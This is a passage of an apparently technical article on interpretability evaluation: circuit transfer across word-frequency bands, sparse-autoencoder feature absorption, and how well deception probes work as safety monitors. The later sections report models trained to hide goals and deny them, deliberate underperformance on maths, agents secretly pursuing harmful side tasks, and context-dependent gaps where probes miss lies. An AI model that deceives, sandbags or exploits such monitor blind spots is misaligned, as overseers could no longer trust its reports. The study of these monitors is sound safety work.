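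Several tests suggested that rare and common words share a computation, though two other results look like evidence for different mechanisms. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and the confidence intervals excluded zero, but the extra overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words were also bigger.

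The first used a core of connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In all models above 70M parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring all five conditions was too strict, as the resulting core recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. This is probably because the model has interchangeable routes, and each search keeps a different selection of them.

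Repeated searches support the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits had nearly the same accuracy on another sample's test prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

The researchers also tested the models without using any circuit. They took the activations at the final position of one prompt, inserted them into another prompt, and checked whether the model produced the first prompt's answer. Models with 160M parameters or more did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

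In a further test, Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's own connections to the strict core and found that these helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. Although the researchers describe the added connections as found in that band alone, the gains match the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore probably include some that other bands share, which would help those bands too, so the test is less convincing than it looks.

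Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components is a shortcut that can also hide failures. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the strict core's accuracy from about 12% to 97%. A circuit that leaves out most of the computation could look faithful in every subgroup when scored this way.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and ablating the feed-forward layers there damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different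 parts of the model.

The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and averaged 58% accuracy on the other rule in a choice between two answers. The tests can therefore find a clear split in a small model built to have one, but a partial difference in an ordinary language model could be much harder to detect.

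For the frequency bands, the smallest advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. These figures are nominal because the calculation treats 15 comparisons per model as independent, although many share circuits.

They did find a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a circuit's own band in all five models. They attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger than under resample ablation but too noisy to be significant.

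An average over a whole band can also hide a smaller group. A 2-point advantage could come from a 20-point advantage on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such groups by comparing circuits prompt by prompt. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, and circuits from different bands matched at least as often as circuits from the same band. This makes a large hidden group less likely, at least for word frequency in this task.

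### When circuits do reveal different mechanisms

These results don't conflict with the evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, because that evidence comes mainly from circuits that failed to transfer. For example, in the study of 136 pairs of prompt variants, some circuits failed on each other's prompts by more than the noise floor. Many of those variants changed the prompt's structure, which varying word frequency doesn't do.

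The clearest case is the comparison between IOI with people's names and IOI with labels such as "Person X". In all three models, each variant's circuit failed the transfer test on the other variant. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 27.0 and 12.7 points, well above the noise floor of 4.0. The overlap between the circuits was 0.30, which by the rough calculation above gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.67, so structure alone would not have shown whether the gap was real.

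Failure in only one direction is more ambiguous. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words had an accuracy of 71.7% on rare words, about 11 points below the circuits found on those words. Circuits for rare words had no such shortfall on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of what the smaller ones use. The pattern did not hold for subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

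Even failure in both directions isn't conclusive, because each search may have kept a different subset of the routes that both groups use. A researcher could repeat both searches, combine the circuits found for each group and test them again. If the failures remain, the researcher could ablate the suspected components in the intact model, as in the positive control, to see whether the two groups depend on different ones.

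*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researchers' choices for one model and one task, and found that the resulting circuits were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be near zero even when two circuits agree on most prompts because both are usually right, as happened with same-band circuits in the frequency study. The result is still a reason to test whether two circuits are equivalent rather than assume that they usually are.

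### Why high scores in every group are not proof

All these tests rely on a faithfulness score, which can rank a worse circuit above a better one of the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing pairs of circuits found by the same method. It ranked the circuits in each pair by faithfulness, measured as average KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts. It then used resample ablation on 100 other prompts to check which circuit more often gave the model's own answer or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second test.

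Across four tasks in pretrained language models, the results were as follows. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by optimisation.

| Search method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
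| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is how much worse the preferred circuit did on the second test, averaged over the misranked pairs. Under resample ablation it was at most 2 points, or one or two answers on 100 prompts, so some of these reversals may be noise. Others may arise because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Zero ablation caused more serious mistakes, especially for Edge-SP.

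The researchers trace many of the errors to the ablation itself. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces those signals, and a circuit can score well because its components happen to work with the replacements. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. Restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

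They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some could have worked by luck, so they searched on one set of prompts and checked the results on a second. When they restored only about 5% of the groups of outside connections, they found a correction for 72 pairs, and 60 of these also worked on the second set. Without that set, they would have overstated how often these small restorations worked.

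A circuit could therefore score well in every subgroup without being the mechanism the model uses. The replaced signals could also create a gap between subgroups if the circuit's components still work with them on one kind of prompt but not on another. Researchers can check for this by measuring the gap again under a second ablation, or with some of the original signals restored. If the gap disappears, it may have come more from the ablation than from how the model processes the two groups.

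## Checking the label given to a neuron or feature

Researchers usually label a unit, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent, after reading the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs are a subgroup, often a very narrow one. In a set of 164,246 sentences, the ten that activate a unit most are 0.006% of the data, and the rest have no influence on the label.

Language models now do most of this checking. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which GPT-4o mini reads the text sequences that most activate a latent, plus others sampled with probability proportional to the latent's activation, and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict which of 14 other sequences activate the latent. Ten of these are random, two are top activations, and two are sampled in proportion to activation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

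Most latents are active on very little text, so the ten random sequences usually contain no activations. A judge that always answered "no" would then score 10/14, or 71%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 84% on a widely used sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The average barely changed between runs with different random seeds, but that doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin checked several other benchmark scores against artificial data with known features, but couldn't do this for labels because the artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words.

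### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the dataset. They took BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked up the sentences that most activated each of a random selection of neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences looked like this:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
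|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They begin with a date and report a historical event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone using only the first dataset would have called the neuron a song-title neuron. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

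Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top activations or random sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), which suggests that the patterns in the top activations were mostly real. However, the readers also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. So a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit of the model.

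Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language. BERT places the four datasets in different regions of its activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to include neighbours that share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction as a whole.

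The third is human error. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56, so some of the patterns probably came more from the annotator than from the sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four, so most trends found in one dataset would not hold in at least one of the others.

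### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A unit can respond to inputs that don't fit its label, or fail to respond to inputs that do. Two measures separate these errors:

precision = (inputs that activate the unit and fit the label) / (all inputs that activate the unit)

recall = (inputs that activate the unit and fit the label) / (all inputs that fit the label)

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Reading the top-activating inputs checks precision only where the unit is most active. It can't check recall, because all of those inputs activate the unit.

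Suppose a latent has the label "insults", and a test set of 100,000 comments contains 1,900 insults in English and 100 in Portuguese. The latent activates on 1,800 of the English insults, on none of the Portuguese ones, and on 200 comments that are not insults.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Insults among the 20 top activations | 20 of 20 |
| Precision | 1,800 / 2,000 = 90% |
| Recall | 1,800 / 2,000 = 90% |
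| F1 | 0.90 |
| Recall on English insults | 1,800 / 1,900 = 95% |
| Recall on Portuguese insults | 0 / 100 = 0% |

The top activations all fit the label, so the label looks perfect to anyone who reads only those. Overall recall is 90%, but that figure is not enough to show that the latent misses every insult in Portuguese. If it had caught them all, overall recall would have been 95%.

### Why a latent for S is silent on "short"

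In sparse autoencoders, training itself can create such gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect feature absorption. They studied latents that respond to a word's first letter, because the correct answer is known for every word. Their main example comes from a public sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B:

1. One latent is active on most words that start with S, so "starts with S" looks like the right label.
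2. The latent is silent on "short", although the model can name the word's first letter and a probe on the same activations detects it.
3. A more specific latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active instead.
4. The specific latent's output points partly in the "starts with S" direction. This part is only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the specific latent is about five times as active, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S signal.
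5. Ablating the specific latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. If the researchers first remove the S part of its output, ablating it has no significant effect.

The specific latent has absorbed the S feature for this word. The reason is that training penalises active latents:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

Every time the word is "short", it also starts with S, so a separate S latent is redundant there. Let p₁ be the share of inputs that are "short", p₂ the share that are other S words, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On "short", the specific latent has an activation of 1 and supplies a share δ of the S signal, so the S latent needs an activation of only 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, and the average sum of activations is

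p₁(2 − δ) + p₂

If "short" makes up 1% of inputs and other S words 9%, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.11 to 0.10. Training therefore favours absorption, since it reduces the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. The proof assumes that the specific latent's output vector can grow longer. If every output vector had to have length 1, the specific latent would need an activation of about 1.41 on "short", which is still less than the total of 2 when both latents are active.

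Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption in small artificial examples. It also appeared in a design that has no such penalty but limits how many latents can be active, because absorption frees a place for another latent. When the strength of the S signal varied, the main latent was sometimes weakly active rather than inactive, which they call partial absorption.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues first allow for harmless splitting, where for example one latent handles capital L and another lowercase l. They count an extra latent as part of the letter's main group if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The absorption rate is then

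absorption rate = (absorbed tokens) / (tokens of the letter that the probe identifies correctly)

A token counts as absorbed if none of the main latents activate, the probe classifies the token correctly, and a single other latent that points in the letter's direction has a clearly larger ablation effect than any other. This test misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so the researchers consider its result an underestimate. The test also doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the spelling information to another position.

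SAEBench uses a more flexible score. On each token that the probe gets right, let M be the main latents' contribution to the letter's direction and A the contribution of other latents. The score is

A / (A + M)

or zero if the main latents account for the full signal by themselves. If the main latents contribute 3 and the others 1, the score is 0.25. The benchmark averages this over tokens and needs no ablation, so it works at every layer. Both measures were built for spelling, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

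When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents in their autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse in every design they tested, though only slightly in one that learns broad and specific features together. The automated label scores generally improved over the same range, so a researcher who went by those scores would have preferred the autoencoders with more absorption.

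Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for 36 autoencoders from SAEBench, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Half are Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the K most active latents on each token, and half use the older ReLU design. The average absorption rate across letters was 22% to 32% for Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents and K of 20 or 40. It was at most 2.4% for Top-K autoencoders with K of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% for the ReLU autoencoders.

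Results for Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents show that raising K is not a good fix. The absorption figures here weight every token equally, so they differ from the averages across letters.

| K | Absorbed tokens | Precision of the main latent | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At K = 640, absorption has disappeared, but the main latent is active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so a single-letter label no longer describes it.

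### Misses that absorption doesn't explain

In the 36 autoencoders, absorption usually didn't explain why a label wrongly covered an input. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed were absorbed.

Many of the others were non-English words. The latent for B missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber", and the latent for M missed a similar family of Indonesian verbs. The probe identified the first letter of 327 verbs that the main latents missed, and only 7 of these were absorbed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model itself encodes the first letter of such words weakly. For the most common type of latent, the probe was right on a median of 97% of the letter's tokens where the latent was active, but on only 36% of those where it was inactive.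 Some of the sparser ReLU autoencoders missed words because none of their latents represented the letter.

The 19% figure does not hold for every autoencoder. In Top-K autoencoders with at least 16,000 latents and K of 80 or less, absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the main latents' misses. Choosing latents that cover at least 70% of a letter also excludes those with the most severe absorption. Low recall alone does not reliably indicate absorption, since the share of tokens missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate across autoencoders.

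Zhang, Lin and colleagues also question the idea that a narrower category absorbs a broader one, as "short" does with words that start with S. In one autoencoder, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to "st" anywhere in a word, including "estanding" and "isStatic". Only 56% of its tokens start with S, so the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

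They add that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found lay inside its main latent, where "inside" means that the main latent was active on at least 70% of the absorbing latent's tokens. This is weaker evidence, because a latent that responded only to "short" and absorbed it completely would also fail that test. In the autoencoders with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing latents' tokens started with a different letter, which is stronger evidence.

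The labels were also often too narrow. In 55% of cases, the chosen latent covered nearly all of its letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only about a third of its activations fitted the label. Only 5% of the latents came close to matching their letter. For example, the latent for B also responds to "getBean" and "listBox", so a better description would be "the letter near the start". This fits researcher Nick Cammarata's argument, cited in the study, that units that seem to respond to unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern.

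A test on new inputs can miss this too. A rule that a language model wrote for the B latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 was only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample had fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching their natural proportions, which favours broad rules.

### Which scores notice a bad label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two sanity checks for the scores. Both start with a unit, a correct label for it, and the known set of inputs that fit the label.

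- The missing labels test marks a random half of the fitting inputs as not fitting, which makes the label too narrow.
- The extra labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number has doubled, which makes the label too broad.

A sensible score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scores on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a label perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. These are some of the results for the real units:

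| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Cosine similarity also passed, as did intersection over union, the overlap ratio that other researchers use to compare circuits.

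When a latent does not activate on some inputs that its label covers, the label is too broad, so the extra labels test is the relevant one. Precision fails this test completely. Asking people whether the top activations fit the label is a form of precision, and it is perhaps the most common check in the field.

The fourth row of the table matters for automated labels, because several studies of language models have scored labels on a mixture of top activations and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. In the insult example, the latent misses 200 of 100,000 comments that fit its label, so 25 random comments have a 5% chance of including at least one of them and a 2.5% chance of including a Portuguese insult. SAEBench uses ten random sequences per latent, which would include a missed insult about 2% of the time.

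Most of the failing scores perform poorly on rare concepts. When a simulated unit was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision detected the extra labels, but most latents are active on a far smaller share of inputs.

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. The tests halve or double the number of fitting inputs, whereas the Portuguese insults are only 5% of all insults. If the latent caught all of them, its F1 would rise only from 0.90 to 0.93.

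### A procedure for checking a label

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets that differ in source and style. A researcher should write the label from some of them and test it on another. If the top activations suggest songs in one dataset and dates in the next, neither label is ready to use. A broader label that covers both is a new hypothesis and should be tested in the same way.

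Next, sample the full range of activations. One way is to divide the inputs that activate the unit into bands by strength, check some from each band, and weight the results by the size of the band. Suppose the strongest 2% of activations fit the label every time, the next 18% fit it 80% of the time and the weakest 80% fit it 40% of the time. The precision is then

0.02 × 1.00 + 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.48

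so more than half of the activations don't fit a label that looked perfect at the top. This is a realistic worry. In a random sample of latents, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a language model could write a rule for 79%, but only 26% of the latents had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. The rules usually described only the core of what activated the latent.

The next step is to collect inputs that fit the label without looking at the unit's activations, and to report recall separately for each subgroup. Inputs can be grouped by properties that also help with circuits, such as language and topic, and by spelling. Rare subgroups need their own samples, either written by a researcher or generated. If the unit doesn't activate on any of 59 independent examples from a subgroup, its recall there is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Generated examples of the labelled concept aren't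 enough to measure precision, which also requires a sample of ordinary text.

Finally, a researcher can train a probe for the same property on the same activations and compare it with the unit on inputs where the unit is inactive. If the probe detects the property on those inputs, the activations contain the information, but the label is wrong about where it is. The researcher can then look for other latents that are active on those inputs and point in the probe's direction, as in the tests for absorption.

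If the probe also fails, the model may encode the property only weakly in that subgroup, as with the Indonesian verbs. But probes, including those that developers use as safety monitors, can miss a property that the model does encode. Before concluding that the encoding is weak, the researcher should add examples from the subgroup to the probe's training data and test the probe again on new examples from it.

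## Checking probes meant to detect deception or harm

Developers like probes as safety monitors because they need little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues note that a probe can reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor has to run another language model over the whole output. A deception probe relies on the explanation that a certain pattern of activations marks deception. But deception includes flat lies, evasions, bluffs and false denials of knowledge, and a probe may detect some of these and miss others.

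### How a deception probe is trained and scored

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train their probes in four steps:

1. Collect about 200 short statements of fact, some true and some false, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert each statement as the model's reply under two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
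3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. This usually cuts the statement off before it turns out true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

The result is a direction w in the space of activations and a constant b. For a new response whose tokens have activations h₁ to hₙ, the score is the average of w · hᵢ + b, and a higher score suggests deception.

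Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here measures how well the probe ranks lies above honest responses. But a monitor needs a threshold. To calculate recall at a 1% false-positive rate, researchers set the threshold so that 1% of honest responses exceed it, then calculate the share of lies that do.

These two measures can differ widely. Suppose every false denial of knowledge scores higher than 94% of honest responses but lower than the top 6%. The AUC for these denials is 0.94, but a threshold that only 1% of honest responses exceed catches none of them. In this invented test set, the other lies are easy to detect:

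| Kind of lie | Share of lies | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements of fact | 90% | 0.99 | 95% |
| False denials of knowledge | 10% | 0.94 | 0% |
| All lies | 100% | 0.985 | 86% |

If all kinds of lie are compared with the same honest responses, the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each kind. It would be 0.94 even if the probe distinguished denials from honest responses no better than chance.

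### High AUC with no lies caught

This happens with real probes too. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a probe on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

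| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.972 |
| Lying because the instructions say to | 0.971 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.936 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.675 |
| Lying about insider trading | 0.338 |

The average AUC was 0.778. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe detected an average of 28% of the lies. It detected none of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, despite the AUC of 0.936.

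That AUC may not reflect deception at all. Denials of knowledge made up 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, has an AUC of 0.916.

False positives can also concentrate in a subgroup. Another of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors caught 88% of these lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials, in which the model truthfully said it didn't know. Its overall false-positive rate was only about 6% because it flagged none of the honest responses that claimed knowledge.

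Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar contrasts in Mistral Small 3.1. At a fixed threshold, a linear probe caught 91% of the lies meant to convince the user and 96% of the deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions. But it caught only 1% of the false denials of hazardous knowledge and 8% of the lies by a model trained to conceal that it knew the user's gender. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but the AUC for the deliberately wrong answers was only 0.64. To catch 96% of them with that AUC, the probe must also have flagged about a third or more of the honest answers.

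### One probe for everything, or one for each type

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which training choices matter most, varying the instruction pair, the layer, the facts and the tokens included. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

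They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. This is plausible, but the result shows only that, within the range they tried, which included just three layers, the instructions matter most. A probe could also respond to some other difference between the two instructions. For example, their standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and hoaxes, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

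| Choice of probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| The best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues chose the single probe using examples held out from three of the datasets. But the gain of 0.108 comes from choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. As with a subgroup picked for its bad score, part of the gain may be luck, especially on the dataset with only 31 honest responses. They rightly describe the figure as a ceiling.

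They ran two checks on this. In the first, they repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of splits, against 6% expected by chance. So the rankings are not just noise, but this check doesn't show how much of the 0.108 gain would remain on new data.

In the second, they used a language model to generate a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12. This supports the idea that knowing the type of deception beforehand helps. But many probes did well on the same synthetic datasets, which suggests that the probes share a general signal. The test scenarios also contained direct requests for each type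 of deception, much like the training instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about lies that arise in other ways. It also doesn't confirm the 0.108 gain for the original ten datasets.

The largest gain was on questions where the model had an incentive to lie about facts it knew. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC on these questions from 0.374 to 0.697, which would still make it a poor monitor. The activations do contain the information, since probes trained directly on examples from each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

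### The FIBS study

The strongest evidence for a single broad probe comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources to detect statements that the model believes are false, deliberately leaving aside the question of intent. The probes range from simple linear ones to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens.

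They tested these probes on agents that were doing a task for a user and, in some runs, had also been told to secretly complete a harmful side task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. The differences in recall were larger. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent began its side task than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

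The probes also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But a high AUC didn't guarantee a good threshold. On Kimi K3, the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest training examples. The transformer probe caught all the deceptive political answers, but the linear probe caught only 17%. Neither flagged any honest answers, so the linear probe's threshold was too high for these questions.

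Recall varied most on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. There were eight such models, each with its own probe trained on the same conversations. The researchers compared false denials of the model's own goal with true denials of goals it did not have:

| Hidden goal or behaviour | AUC | Recall at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
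| Promoting animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praising the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Failing maths questions in English on purpose | 0.63 | 5% |

A probe's AUC is a poor guide to the share of lies it catches. The probe for self-promotion has a higher AUC than the one for assuming the user is a woman, but the share of lies it catches is only about a third as large. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers, worked about as well as the probe on these models, with a median AUC of 0.91 for both.

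### The same denial under two user tiers

The Bird Labs model was designed to test whether a probe depends on context. One line of its instructions gives the user's tier. When enterprise users ask about graphics processors, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, and it denies having this goal if they ask. For free users, it behaves like the original model. On test questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users.

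The probe flagged 94% of the denials when an enterprise user asked about the goal, but 2% when a free user asked. Both results used the same threshold, set at a 2% false-positive rate. If enterprise users made up 95% of the test conversations, the overall figure would be 89%, which would hide the difference between tiers.

The 2% is not simply a failure to detect lies, because the model's denial to free users is arguably true. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to have no hidden goal when talking to them. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona for each tier, and that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, a lie detector should not flag the denial. But this may not fully explain the result. The free-tier AUC was 0.75, well above chance, which means the probe ranked these denials somewhat above honest denials of other goals.

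The low figure is a problem for an auditor whichever reading is correct. The auditor wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal in any context, but would see almost no sign of one by testing it only as a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may detect no risk if the harmful persona isn't active during the test.

They offer a similar explanation for the model that fails maths questions on purpose. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they put a maths question and the model's own answer to it earlier in the conversation. They take this as evidence that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until the conversation includes an example. However, they had kept only those denials where the model's written reasoning showed the goal, so it is hard to argue that the model was unaware of it. The probe may instead miss some lies of this kind.

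### Where the labels come from

A gap in probe performance between kinds of deception can also come from the labels. Deception is unusually hard to label because the same sentence can be a lie when one model says it and true when another does. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be denying. It also reports label errors in the benchmark scenarios about hazardous questions, so some of the lies that probes missed in those scenarios may not have been lies.

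Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their training data by using falsehoods that anyone can identify from the conversation or from common knowledge. About three quarters of their examples add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to a conversation from an existing dataset. The original answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, most of the conversations are artificial, and only 5.5% include the model's reasoning.

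A set of lies can cover many subjects and still contain only one kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about history, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in geography and science. But all the lies came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests, trained on labels from a language model. Unlabelled passages are excluded from both training and evaluation. If those passages are mostly ambiguous requests, the reported score gives little evidence of how well the probe handles them. The study adds that detecting other harms, such as help with biological weapons, will require separate training data, policies and evaluations.

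### Several targeted probes or one broad one

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes that match. They also suggest that several specialised probes together might be more robust than one general probe. But false alarms accumulate across probes, as they do across repeated significance tests. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses independently, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and this stricter threshold would miss more lies. Probes that respond to the same inputs accumulate fewer false alarms, but they also add fewer new detections. The scores of six probes in the study, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, so running all six would add little.

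Al Zami and colleagues measured the cost of combining two detectors in Llama 3.3 70B. One used the difference between the model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. The other targeted false denials of knowledge. To build it, they gave the model the same scripted denial after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then took the difference in activations. They combined the detectors by adding their scores:

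| Detector | Lies caught at a shared threshold | Honest responses flagged at that threshold | Lies caught when 1% of honest responses are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive characters | 41% | 3% | 47% |
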